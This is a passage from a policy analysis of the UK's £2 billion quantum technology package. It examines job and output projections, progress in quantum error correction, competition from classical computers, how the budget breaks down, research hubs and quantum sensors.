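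IBM did not split the other 96,000 jobs between suppliers and household spending. In the CBI Economics estimate, suppliers contributed £420 million of GVA and household spending £440 million. A similar split would put nearly 50,000 of the 96,000 jobs in businesses that serve households, such as shops, cafés and hairdressers. These jobs would need no more skill than the same jobs elsewhere.

### How many of the jobs would be additional

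A job is additional if it would not have existed otherwise. The multiplier cannot show whether a job is additional, because input-output tables treat all new activity as extra. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall point out that the method does not account for a growing industry taking workers or materials from another. This omission is reasonable when many suitable people are out of work, but much less so when the jobs need engineers who already have several employers to choose from.

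HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which officials have to follow when comparing ways to spend public money, tells them not to count multiplier effects as benefits. Almost any public spending has these effects, whether or not the project is worthwhile, because it raises someone's income and that person then spends more. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall show how counting them can mislead, using the example of a new green energy plant that costs £200 million and a refit of an old one that costs £100 million and cuts emissions by the same amount. An ordinary comparison favours the refit, with benefits 2.7 times its costs against 1.3 times for the new plant. With a multiplier of 1.9 applied to the cost of each, the new plant comes out £81 million ahead, only because it is more expensive.

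The HM Treasury guide also covers displacement, where gains in one place cause losses in another nearby. It applies the same idea to the whole economy in its example of a government loan. The business that gets the loan takes on workers whom other, perhaps more productive, firms might have hired. The benefit to the country is the difference between what those workers produce at the business and what they would have produced elsewhere.

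For the quantum sector, that difference could still be large. If 30,000 people moved from jobs with average output to jobs producing £128,020 each, national output would rise by about £2 billion a year, though total employment might not rise at all. The gain in output would probably be smaller, because people with the skills to build quantum computers already tend to produce more than average.

Defenders of the projection can fairly reply that the multiplier is meant to describe gross activity. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall distinguish economic impact assessments, which estimate how much activity is connected to an industry or investment, from the cost-benefit analysis that the Treasury requires. An impact assessment can properly count all 126,100 jobs, and it can usefully show, for instance, which suppliers would suffer if a quantum company moved abroad. The Treasury also lets departments mention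 effects on GDP and GVA when they explain a policy's aims. However, it is a mistake to write that quantum technology would "create" the jobs, because the method shows only that it would support them.

### What an earlier programme achieved

An earlier government programme committed £172 million to 136 quantum projects between 2018 and 2025, and participants put in another £70 million, almost all of it from industry. To estimate what the public money added, *Impact Evaluation of ISCF Quantum Technologies* (Glass, Knee and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that won funding with companies that applied but did not win it.

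On average, the 43 funded companies surveyed by Glass and colleagues had each gained about three quantum researchers, while unsuccessful applicants had gained none. Multiplying that average gain by the programme's 158 businesses gives 474 additional quantum research jobs, or 316 using the median. Glass and colleagues put the cost at £540,000 per job, although dividing their £242 million total by 474 jobs gives about £510,000.

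The estimate of jobs created by the programme rises from 316 to 11,060 when it counts every employee of the funded companies, not just quantum researchers. In the higher figure, the average funded company gained 70 more staff than an unsuccessful applicant. The median company gained only ten, so a few large employers account for most of the total.

The lower numbers are the better guide to quantum employment, but they may overstate the programme's effect, because the unsuccessful applicants may have been weaker companies from the start. They may also miss commercial success that comes later, since the programme paid for research, including many small feasibility studies. At £510,000 each, 30,000 direct jobs would cost about £15 billion, so sales and private investment would have to pay for most of them.

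### A local version of the projection

Oxford Economics made a similar projection for one region in its February 2026 study of Sussex and Greater Brighton. It estimated that the area's quantum computing sector could support 25,000 to 40,800 UK jobs by 2050. Of these, 7,000 to 11,400 would be in South East England and the rest, more than 70%, elsewhere in the UK.

The regional total of 40,800 jobs is hard to reconcile with the national projections. The midpoint of the optimistic national figures for 2045 and 2055 gives about 137,000 jobs for 2050, and the regional total is 30% of that. Sussex has a university strong in quantum research and specialist suppliers of vacuum equipment and magnetic shielding. But it is not among the eight leading clusters named by the Quantum Skills Taskforce (2025), a group of experts from industry, universities and government. If four areas had prospects as good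 as Sussex's, their combined total would exceed the optimistic projection for the whole UK.

Oxford Economics estimated that, without sufficient funding, the effects on output and employment could be around 40% smaller, and probably smaller still in the long run. If the same were true nationally, sufficient funding would account for about 50,000 of the 126,100 jobs, and the rest would exist without it. The 50,000 includes workers who would otherwise have had jobs elsewhere. It is a rough estimate, because the study's public summary does not define "sufficient" or separate public funding from private investment.

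### Who would do the work

A shortage of workers could limit growth well before 2045. The Quantum Skills Taskforce, chaired by Professor Sheila Rowan, found that quantum specialists, such as algorithm designers and experimental physicists, were in short supply in Britain and abroad. These specialists usually need a PhD and sometimes several more years of research. The taskforce expected demand for them to keep growing for at least ten years and said the UK would have to recruit some from overseas.

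The government funded more than 570 quantum PhD students between 2014 and 2023, and has promised to fund more than 1,000 between 2024 and 2034. The taskforce found that the government was on course to keep this promise, but could not tell whether 1,000 would be enough. In the optimistic scenario, 1,000 would not be enough unless very few of the new staff needed a PhD, even if every graduate stayed in the UK and went into quantum computing. The sector would have to add about 2,200 people a year between 2034 and 2045. If one in five needed a doctorate, that would require about 440 new PhDs a year, more than four times the promised rate.

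The taskforce expected engineers and technicians to outnumber specialists such as physicists among the new staff as companies move from experiments to manufacturing. It found that most of these roles would need some training in quantum technology but no deep knowledge of it. The NQCC also wants software developers, sales staff and systems architects. Companies can train people for these jobs through apprenticeships or short courses, much faster than they can train physicists.

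Many other industries also want the engineers and technicians that quantum companies need. The taskforce found that several engineering and technical roles were already hard to fill, and that wider shortages could make this worse. If a quantum company hires a vacuum engineer from another British manufacturer, that manufacturer is left with a vacancy. Training more engineers, or recruiting them from abroad, would make more of the projected jobs a net addition to UK employment.

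The taskforce also thought some of the largest long-term increases in demand could come from companies that use quantum computers. The 126,100 figure excludes their staff, but a bank that wants to use a quantum computer will compete for some of the same specialists as the companies that build them. Greater success for the technology may therefore make it harder for its makers to fill 30,000 jobs.

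## When quantum computers could become commercially useful

The £212 billion projection assumes that industry starts getting commercial value from quantum computers in 2035. Oxford Economics presented this as the later of two possible dates, but it is close to the earliest date that the government's timetable allows. Error correction improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, and a useful machine by the mid-2030s is possible. Its first uses would probably be in chemistry and materials, which contribute little to the £212 billion. The jobs projection also depends on the technology, because companies will not employ 30,000 people for long to build machines that are not useful to customers.

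### Why useful machines need error correction

If each operation has a probability p of error, the chance of completing n operations without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding of Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) gives the error rates of today's physical qubits as between one in 100 and one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, a calculation of 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error. For 10,000 operations the chance is about one in 22,000, and for a billion it is effectively zero.

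To get back to a 37% chance with a billion operations, the error rate has to fall to one in a billion, a million times lower than on good hardware today. In *Scalable logical qubits*, Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) expect the easiest useful applications to need at least 100 logical qubits with an even lower error rate, about one in ten billion. Demanding chemistry problems and code-breaking would need more than 1,000 logical qubits and a rate of one in 10¹⁵. They concluded that better physical qubits alone could not reach these rates. All three work for companies developing quantum computers.

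Adding physical qubits to a logical qubit helps only if they fix more errors than they introduce. This happens when the physical error rate p is below a threshold, p_th. For the surface code, a widely used way of arranging the qubits in a grid, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives a threshold of roughly 0.7% to 1.1%.

Physicists describe the size of a code by its distance, d. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors at once, and one of distance 9 any four. When the physical error rate, p, is below the threshold, p_th, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), so each increase of two in the distance divides it by p_th/p. With a threshold of 1% and a physical error rate of 0.5%, each step only halves the logical error rate, and reducing it a millionfold takes 20 steps. If the physical rate is 0.1%, each step cuts the logical rate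 tenfold and six steps are enough. Larger distances require more qubits, so modest improvements in hardware can save a very large number of them.

The best measurements so far come from Helios, a 98-qubit machine built by the company Quantinuum that uses electrically trapped ions as qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers stored a logical qubit in codes of three sizes and measured how often it failed per round of error checks:

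- With 13 physical qubits (distance 3), the error rate was 5.5 in 10,000.
- With 37 physical qubits (distance 5), it was 3.8 in 100,000.
- With 73 physical qubits (distance 7), it was 5 in a million.

Each step reduced the error rate about twelvefold. If that continued, distance 15 would bring it to about 2.4 in ten billion, well below the one in a billion needed here. A logical qubit of distance d in this code takes (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits, including those used for checking, so distance 15 takes 337. A machine with 100 of these logical qubits would need about 34,000 physical qubits, and one with 1,000 about 337,000. The true numbers would be higher, because a single operation can take several rounds of checks and some operations need extra qubits.

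### The UK's milestones

The UK government measures progress in QuOps, or coherent quantum operations. Its *National Quantum Strategy Missions* (2023) defines the count as the number of operations a machine can perform before a single logical error, and puts the fastest machines of the time at a few hundred. Researchers usually count one logical qubit running for one step as one operation, so a machine with 1,000 logical qubits that runs for a million steps would perform a billion QuOps.

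The table compares the dates in the missions document with those the NQCC gave in March 2026. The last column extends the Helios trend to the error rate each milestone requires.

| Milestone | Missions document, 2023 | NQCC, 2026 | Error rate needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million QuOps | 2028 | 2030 | One in a million | 121 |
| 1 billion QuOps | 2032 | 2033 | One in a billion | 337 |
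| 1 trillion QuOps | 2035 | 2035 | One in a trillion | 661 |

The first date has slipped by two years and the second by one, but the last has not moved, so the industry now has five years instead of seven to get from a million operations to a trillion. Larger error-correcting codes suppress errors so strongly that this is more plausible than it sounds. On the Helios trend, going from a billion operations to a trillion takes only about twice as many physical qubits per logical qubit.

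The planned purchase does not fit these dates. In the article that gives the 2033 milestone, the NQCC also wrote that the machines bought with up to £1 billion should be capable of a billion operations by 2031. The government would own such machines two years before the NQCC expects the state of the art to reach that level. The competition brief for ProQure, the UK government's *Funding competition Contracts for Innovation*, says only that the purchase will come "beyond 2030". A supplier that won an order in 2030 would have about a year to meet the 2031 date. The 2033 date looks more realistic, though it also depends on hardware nobody has built yet.

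A billion operations may also be too few for much commercial work. The NQCC's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) associates large-scale commercially relevant computing with a trillion operations, which both timetables put in 2035. So even the scenario behind the £212 billion, which is more cautious than the 2029 one, assumes that the national programme meets its final target on time. The 2029 scenario is very hard to defend, because it has businesses profiting from quantum computers a year before the NQCC expects a machine to perform a million operations.

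### Hardware results in 2025 and 2026

The Helios result is the strongest evidence that a machine could reach these milestones, but it tested only memory, because the researchers stored one logical qubit and did no calculation with it. They saw only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 in a million. To run operations on pairs of logical qubits, they had to use smaller codes that would fit on the machine, and the error rate was 7 in 100,000 per operation.

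They also worked out the corrections after the experiment, but a working computer has to do this during the calculation. AI could help. Lavasani and colleagues tested two neural networks that took only a few hundred microseconds per round, fast enough to keep up with Helios. The networks were less accurate than the slower method, so each step up in code size cut errors seven- or eightfold instead of twelvefold.

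Superconducting machines, which use chilled electrical circuits as qubits, are much faster but less accurate. Google built a logical qubit from 101 physical ones in 2024, according to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit*. Its error rate was about 0.14% per round and fell by a factor of 2.1 with each step in code size. At that rate of improvement, a logical qubit would need about 4,000 physical qubits to reach one error in a billion rounds, compared with 337 on the Helios trend. Starr (2026) reported in *Google's Quantum Computer Just Achieved a Major Breakthrough With 'Magic States'* that Google has since made progress with "magic states", which are specially prepared qubits. They let an error-corrected machine perform operations its code cannot do directly, such as T and Toffoli gates, which useful algorithms need in very large numbers.

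IBM and the University of Chicago ran a much larger calculation in 2026 by detecting errors without correcting them. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, used 64 qubits for the calculation and 12 more to check it. They threw away every run in which a check found an error, which cut the effective error rate of the gates about tenfold. Only about one run in 2,600 passed, leaving 1,389 results after 14.5 minutes. If a calculation twice as long lost runs at the same rate, about one in seven million would pass. Martiel and colleagues accept that detection alone cannot scale indefinitely. A news report by Rojas (2026), *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, blurred the difference between detecting and correcting errors by describing the 70 logical qubits in a related IBM run as "error corrected".

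The same caution applies to some results from neutral-atom machines, which hold uncharged atoms in place with lasers. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms in September 2026, but it used a distance-2 code, which can detect an error but not correct it, as Ivezic (2026) explained in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. Atom Computing's result is closer to what a useful machine needs. The company corrected errors over repeated rounds, and logical errors fell as it added physical qubits, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026). In simulations of another neutral-atom design, *A Universal Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing Architecture with Globally Driven Atom Arrays* (2026) found that a distance-17 code would be enough to keep errors below one in a billion rounds.

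There is much less evidence for photonic machines, which compute with particles of light, and for silicon ones, which use single electrons or atoms in a chip. Troyer and colleagues cite twelve recent papers on logical qubits, all using superconducting, trapped-ion or neutral-atom machines. This affects the UK more than most countries, because several of the NQCC's British partners are developing photonic machines (Orca Computing and Aegiq) or silicon ones (Quantum Motion). Silicon is attractive because chipmakers already know how to work with it, but impurities disturb the qubits. *Quantum technologies* (Elliott and Vijayan, 2026) describes work at the University of Manchester to purify silicon for prototype quantum computers. Researchers there are still trying to scale up the process.

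A benchmark published in September 2026 shows how far all these machines have to go. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest random test calculation that each machine could complete reliably. Helios managed 1,504 operations, Google's Willow chip 216 and an IBM processor 204. The researchers estimated that a standard chemistry problem would need a score of 340 million, more than 200,000 times the Helios result. (They call the score QUOPS, but its operations are more demanding than the UK's QuOps, so the two scales do not match.) On error-corrected logical qubits, Helios scored only 40, because a small code adds a lot of extra work and removes few errors.

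Speed is a separate problem, and no machine yet combines Helios's accuracy with Willow's speed. Willow ran about 20 million of these operations a second and Helios about 300. Finishing the chemistry problem in five days would require about 800 a second, but the error-corrected version of Helios ran five.

Proctor and colleagues also calculated that quantum computers without error correction, if they kept improving at their past rate, could not solve the chemistry problem until between 2050 and 2070. A date of 2035 therefore requires error correction to work at large scale.

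### What a useful calculation would take

The chemistry problem in that benchmark is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms in the enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Factories make ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, so chemists want to know how the enzyme does it without either. FeMoco's electrons interact so strongly that its energy is hard to calculate with ordinary methods. Researchers use two simplified models of it, one with 54 orbitals (the places that electrons can occupy) and the other with 76.

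| Estimate | Model | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues | 54 orbitals | Surface code | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| Low and colleagues | 76 orbitals | Surface code | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| Koh and colleagues | 76 orbitals | Trapped ions, surface code | 6.1 to 15.7 million | 1.4 days |
| *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* | 54 orbitals | Cat qubits | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |

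*Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) reproduced both of Low and colleagues' estimates to within 3%. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) gives the higher trapped-ion number, which includes the extra ions needed to link many small processors into one machine. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives the very low number. Cat qubits suppress one of the two kinds of quantum error in the hardware itself, so a much simpler code can deal with the other. All four estimates are for machines that do not exist, and they range from thousands of qubits to millions depending on the hardware assumed.

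The Helios trend gives a number in between. According to Proctor and colleagues, the larger FeMoco model needs 1,459 logical qubits and about a billion Toffoli gates. At 661 physical qubits per logical qubit, that comes to about 960,000 physical qubits, not counting those that prepare magic states. Even on this favourable estimate, the machine would need nearly 10,000 times as many qubits as Helios has. Rojas quotes Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who co-authored the benchmark with many Quantinuum staff, as saying that a scaled-up version of Helios could be useful with "less than a million physical qubits".

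The number of operations needed to simulate FeMoco also depends on how a QuOp is defined. The larger model needs about a billion if only Toffoli gates are counted, and the machines the government wants by 2031 might be able to run it. It needs at least 1.5 trillion if every logical qubit is counted at every step, as researchers usually assume. According to the missions document, a billion operations should speed up drug discovery, which seems optimistic if operations are counted the usual way.

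Optimisation, which means finding the best of many possible plans, is a harder case for quantum computers. Suppose a haulage company has N possible delivery plans and the only quantum shortcut is Grover's method, which needs about 0.785√N checks. Low and colleagues' machine would perform about 32,000 Toffoli gates a second. If scoring one plan takes 1,000 Toffoli gates, the machine would score 32 plans a second. A cluster of 1,000 ordinary processor cores, each scoring a million plans a second, would score a billion plans a second.

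The two take equally long when N ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.785√N ÷ 32, which gives about 600 trillion plans and a running time of one week. On any smaller problem the ordinary cluster finishes first. In that week the quantum computer would perform about 19 billion Toffoli gates, roughly 19 times as many as FeMoco needs. The speeds are only illustrative, but with a cluster ten times larger, the break-even running time rises to ten weeks. Good planning software also rules out whole groups of bad plans without scoring each one, so it would be harder to beat than this example assumes.

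### Which industries have a large known speedup

Troyer and colleagues name two kinds of problem for which quantum computers have strong prospects: simulating molecules, materials and other quantum systems, and breaking certain kinds of encryption. For these, the advantage over the best methods known for ordinary computers can be vast, and it grows quickly with the size of the problem. For most optimisation and financial risk calculations, the best general quantum methods offer only a modest speedup, like that of Grover's algorithm. The table applies this distinction to the industries in the Oxford Economics report.

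| Industry | Most plausible use | Known quantum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | Simulating drug molecules and enzymes | Large for some molecules |
| Chemical products | Designing catalysts | Large for some reactions |
| Electrical manufacturing | Simulating battery and chip materials | Large for some materials |
| Oil and gas | Refining chemistry; planning | Large for some chemistry, modest for planning |
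| Defence | Code-breaking; logistics | Large for code-breaking, modest for logistics |
| Agriculture | Better fertiliser, made by other industries | Large but indirect |
| Financial services | Pricing and risk | Modest |
| Transport | Routes and timetables | Modest |
| Business services | Research and engineering; little else | Large for a few firms, modest or none for most |

Most of the projection depends on uses for which nobody has found a large quantum speedup. The three industries at the bottom of the table account for about 7 of the 8 percentage points in the projected long-run gain. If they gained nothing, the 2045 figure would fall from £212 billion to roughly £25 billion. Assuming no gain at all is too pessimistic, since research and engineering firms could still benefit, and banks might profit from even a small advantage in speed.

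In *UK Commits £2 Billion to Quantum Technologies, Launches First-of-Its-Kind Procurement Programme* (2026), Ivezic similarly called the £212 billion "aspirational, not analytical" and expected large benefits in fewer industries than the marketing suggests. Ivezic runs a quantum consultancy and praised ProQure's design. ITPro's *The UK government wants to be a global leader in quantum computing* (2026) also reported doubts within the industry about the government's targets, including whether the machines will be commercially viable.

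Even a large speedup in computing may raise productivity only modestly. A drug company that simulates molecules better can choose drug candidates more wisely, but it still has to spend years testing them on patients.

### Competition from ordinary computers

A quantum computer has to beat the ordinary computers of its time, and those keep improving. In 2019 Google's researchers ran a calculation on a quantum computer in 200 seconds and estimated that a supercomputer would take 10,000 years. Other researchers eventually cut the time on ordinary hardware to minutes.

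Much the same happened in 2026. On 30 July IBM and the University of Chicago announced that the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". By November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, had reproduced IBM's 64-qubit calculation on eight graphics processors. The processors took 864 seconds, against 870 on IBM's machine. Their results were also much more accurate, scoring at least 0.908 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while IBM could guarantee only 0.349.

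These calculations had no commercial purpose, so losing to ordinary computers on them does not rule out useful quantum computing. The chemistry results are more damaging because they concern FeMoco, for years a standard example of a problem that needed a quantum computer. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reports that ordinary computers have now simulated a FeMoco model to the precision chemists usually want.

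Koh and colleagues compared the prices of quantum and ordinary computing for seven chemical systems. They assumed that an hour on a full-scale quantum computer would cost $7,000, which they considered optimistic. Ordinary computing was cheaper for six of the seven. For the smallest ruthenium catalyst they studied, the ordinary calculation needed about six days on a single processor core, or a little over two hours on a 64-core server. The quantum calculation would take a day and cost $168,000. For the seventh system, FeMoco, the quantum calculation would cost about $230,000, and whether that is cheaper than ordinary computing depends on which classical method is used and how its cost is extrapolated.

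Chemistry calculations on quantum computers also depend on ordinary computers for their starting point. The standard quantum method begins with an approximate description of the molecule and succeeds with a probability equal to the squared overlap between that description and the true answer. If the squared overlap is 0.01, about one run in 100 succeeds. In one test on an enzyme that breaks down drugs in the liver, Koh and colleagues found that a classical calculation could reach the wrong solution without any obvious sign of trouble. That solution's squared overlap with their best answer was more than ten billion times smaller than that of a good starting point.

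The same work also gives some reason for optimism about quantum computers. Some published reference energies for this enzyme were wrong by up to 20 times the usual tolerance, so chemists cannot always trust results from ordinary computers. Koh and colleagues stopped four of the seven classical calculations before they reached the required precision, and had to extrapolate the cost of finishing some of them. In all seven cases, the quantum machine's running time was shorter than the total classical processor time. If competition pushed the quantum machine's hourly price well below $7,000, it would be the cheaper option for more of these problems.

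Quantum algorithms have also improved. An early method for the smaller FeMoco model needed about 10¹⁵ T gates, according to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), while a recent one needs about 340 million, roughly three million times fewer, although it uses about ten times as many logical qubits. Hardware has improved far less over the same period. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports that useful machines may also need far fewer physical qubits than researchers had thought. Even Ivezic accepts that error correction has advanced faster than most people expected.

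The optimists make a strong case that a quantum computer could solve some hard problems in chemistry and materials by the late 2030s. Their case is much weaker for the projected gains in business services, finance and transport, which need either a new kind of algorithm or much faster machines.

### What a delay would do to the 2045 figure

The projection for 2045 depends heavily on when quantum computers become commercially viable. In both published scenarios, the gains follow much the same path from the year of first commercial use, so the effect of a later start can reasonably be estimated by delaying the whole path. If commercial use began in 2040, for example, the gain in 2045 would be the one that the 2035 scenario shows for 2040. The estimates below apply each percentage to an economy of about £3 trillion, the size implied by the published 2045 figure.

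| First commercial use | Productivity gain in 2045 | Extra output in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8% | £239 billion (published) |
| 2035 | 7% | £212 billion (published) |
| 2040 | 4% | About £120 billion (estimate) |
| 2045 | 1% | About £30 billion (estimate) |

A five-year delay would therefore remove more than two-fifths of the projected £212 billion gain, and a ten-year delay about six-sevenths. If commercially useful quantum computers arrived six years early, the gain would increase by only 13%.

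A gain of 1% in the first year is also generous. A calculation the size of FeMoco would take 8.6 hours, so one machine could complete about 1,000 of them in a year. If British firms could use 100 such machines from the first day, each calculation would have to be worth about £300,000 to add £30 billion to the economy.

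## What the £2 billion pays for

Half of the £2 billion is for buying quantum computers after 2030. The other half is a four-year research budget that the government had announced before March 2026. About a third of the research budget goes to sensing and networking, which fall outside the £212 billion projection because Oxford Economics modelled only computing.

### How the budget lines fit together

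The science department listed most of the spending in the notes to *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*. The entry for the skills centre in the table below comes from the Treasury's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*. The figure for testing machines comes from *UK leads the world into the quantum age*, published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the funding body that runs most of these programmes.

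| Budget line | Amount | Where it seems to belong |
|---|---|---|
| Buying large quantum computers | Up to £1 billion | Separate, after 2030 |
| Quantum computing | Over £500 million | Four-year budget |
| Sensing, navigation, skills and infrastructure | Over £400 million | Four-year budget |
| Sensing and navigation | £205 million | Inside the £400 million |
| Networking | £125 million | Probably inside the £400 million |
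| Infrastructure | £90 million | Inside the £400 million |
| Skills and commercialisation | £20 million | Inside the £400 million |
| Commercialisation skills centre | £12 million | Probably inside the £20 million for skills |
| Independent testing of machines | £20 million | Probably inside the computing line |
| Five research hubs | £13.8 million | Unclear |

The science department presented its list as a breakdown of "over £1 billion", but the items add up to more than £1.35 billion, so some must overlap. Sensing, networking, infrastructure and skills come to £440 million, which fits the "over £400 million" figure. The department did not mention networking when it described that figure, but the other three items total only £315 million, so networking is almost certainly included.

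UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gives the exact research budget as £1,013 million. Subtracting £440 million leaves £573 million for computing, or £559 million if the hubs' £13.8 million is a separate item. Both amounts fit the published wording, "over £500 million", so whether the hub money is separate can't be determined from these figures.

It is also unclear which budget line pays for the first phase of ProQure, in which eleven companies will share more than £140 million to develop prototypes. The Treasury described the whole procurement programme as "worth up to £1 billion", so the money could come out of that, leaving about £860 million for the machines. But in December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade described the £1 billion as the budget for purchases "beyond 2030", which suggests that the prototypes are funded separately. If the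 money comes from the computing line, it takes up about a quarter of that line.

On the most likely reading, then, computing gets nearly £1.6 billion of the £2 billion, and sensing and networking get £330 million.

### How much of the money was new

The evening before the announcement, *UK’s Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement* (Schomberg, 2026) reported the finance ministry as saying that the £2 billion included £1 billion of earlier commitments. *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* (WiredGov, 2026) identifies those commitments as the money that UKRI announced in December 2025. The science department nonetheless listed the research budget among "the investments announced today".

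| Announcement | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Quantum Strategy, March 2023 | £2.5 billion | Ten years from 2024 | £250 million |
| Computing programme, June 2025 | £670 million, of which over £500 million in the four years from April 2026 | Partly to 2037 | Over £125 million in the four years |
| UKRI budget, December 2025 | £1,013 million | Four years from April 2026 | £253 million |
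| March 2026 package | Up to £2 billion | The same four years, plus purchases after 2030 | – |

The government had announced most of the computing money even earlier. In June 2025 it promised £670 million for quantum computing in *Tech innovators backed to set up and scale up in Britain*. More than £500 million of this was for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to techUK's *How the UK is backing quantum* (2025). The computing line in the March package is the same size and covers the same years, so it is almost certainly the same money being announced for the third time.

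The remaining £170 million or so of the £670 million falls outside those four years. Much of it is probably for the NQCC, since few British research organisations have been promised funding for as long. techUK's *Ambitious quantum computing mission officially funded as part of the Industrial Strategy* gives 2037 as the end of the centre's funding commitment.

Only the plan to spend up to £1 billion on machines was therefore new in March. UKRI's current budget ends in March 2030, and the government plans to buy the machines after that. Future ministers will have to find most or all of the money, and they could reduce the amount.

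The research budget still exceeds past spending. Three weeks before the March announcement, Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, told the House of Lords that investment was rising from £1 billion over the last decade to £1 billion over the next four years (Hansard (2026)). That is a rise from about £100 million a year to £253 million, before allowing for inflation.

In the 2023 National Quantum Strategy, the previous, Conservative government had already promised £2.5 billion over ten years. The new research budget comes to almost exactly the same amount per year. If UKRI continued spending at its 2029–30 rate until 2034, and the government spent £100 million in each of the two years before the new budget began, the ten-year total would be about £2.4 billion. On those assumptions, the research programme only keeps the 2023 promise, and the purchase of machines is the only addition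 to it.

Most of the growth in UKRI's budget is in help for companies, as its yearly figures show.

| Financial year | Research on government priorities | Support for companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | £84 million | £85 million | £169 million |
| 2027–28 | £98 million | £151 million | £249 million |
| 2028–29 | £126 million | £171 million | £297 million |
| 2029–30 | £118 million | £180 million | £298 million |

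UKRI warned that these amounts could change. Its delivery plan for the year (UKRI, 2026) also set a target for its programmes to attract at least £3 of additional investment for every £1 of public money, over at least five years. For quantum alone, that would mean about £3 billion of additional investment. In the industrial programme that ran from 2018 to 2025, participants contributed £70 million alongside £172 million of public money, or about 40p for every £1.

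The new target is easier than that comparison suggests, because UKRI will also count venture capital that companies raise later. The UK Government wrote in its June 2026 progress report that Oxford Quantum Circuits had raised £260 million and Quantum Motion $160 million. But the state-owned British Business Bank provided £100 million of the first sum and £40 million of the second. That £140 million is not listed in the March package.

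In the Lords debate, Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, argued that the technology was advancing faster than the government was raising its spending. Vallance replied that companies needed far more capital than any government "could or should give". If he is right, the programme's success depends more on private investors than on how ministers divide the £1 billion.

### The five research hubs

The national programme began in 2014 with university research hubs. Roger McKinlay of UKRI told a UK Parliament committee that the hubs had worked on commercialisation from the start, and that a larger industrial programme followed in 2018. He said that to get universities and companies to work together, one UKRI council pays the universities and Innovate UK, the agency for business innovation, pays the companies.

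The current hubs started in 2024 with more than £100 million of government money, according to QCS Hub's *New quantum research hubs announced*. The extra £13.8 million adds less than 14% to that, or about £2.8 million per hub if they share it equally.

| Hub | Lead universities | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Q-BIOMED | University College London and Cambridge | Brain scanners, blood tests and other medical sensors |
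| QuSIT | Birmingham | Sensing, imaging and timing |
| QEPNT | Glasgow | Navigation and timing without satellites |
| IQN | Heriot-Watt, in Edinburgh | Quantum networks |
| QCi3 | Oxford | Quantum computing |

UKRI counts more than 120 industrial partners across the hubs. QuSIT has created 14 companies, according to its director, Michael Holynski. These figures show that companies want to work with the hubs, but not how much the resulting products sell for.

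### Brain scanners, gas leaks and navigation

Quantum sensors are closer to everyday use than quantum computers, because a useful sensor may need only one small cloud of atoms rather than thousands of qubits that work together without errors.

A wearable brain scanner measures the magnetic fields that nerve cells produce when they fire. Outside the head, these fields are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Some hospitals already measure them with superconducting sensors, but the sensors need liquid helium and sit in a large fixed helmet, so the patient has to keep still.

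The newer sensors are small glass cells of warm rubidium vapour. A laser lines up the atoms so that they let its light through. A magnetic field tilts the atoms, which then absorb more of the light, and a detector measures the drop in transmitted light. The sensors rest on the scalp and move with the head, but the patient must still be in a room shielded from outside magnetic fields.

That makes the scanner especially suitable for children with epilepsy, who may find it hard to stay still while doctors look for the source of their seizures. The medical hub's co-director, John Morton, expects the new funding to speed up the hub's work on earlier diagnosis, according to Q-BIOMED's *UK Government announces major funding boost for quantum technologies*. Cerca Magnetics, which grew out of research at the University of Nottingham, already sells such scanners to research centres. The science department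 described their use in Alzheimer's diagnosis only as a possibility "in the years to come".

Cameras that find gas leaks use detectors that can register single photons. A laser sends out pulses at two close wavelengths, and methane absorbs only one of them. If 100 photons come back at the unaffected wavelength and 80 at the other, methane absorbed the missing 20. The amount of methane along the path is proportional to ln(100/80). The time the photons take to return gives the distance to the surface that reflected them. For a surface 100 metres away, this is about 667 billionths of a second. An energy company could use such a camera to find a leak on a large site without sending someone to check every pipe.

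Navigation is harder. Ships and aircraft can already work out their position without satellites by measuring their own acceleration, but small errors build up quickly. If the sensor has a constant error b, the position is wrong by about ½bt² after a time t. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, puts the position out by 180 metres after ten minutes, while an error 100 times smaller puts it out by 1.8 metres.

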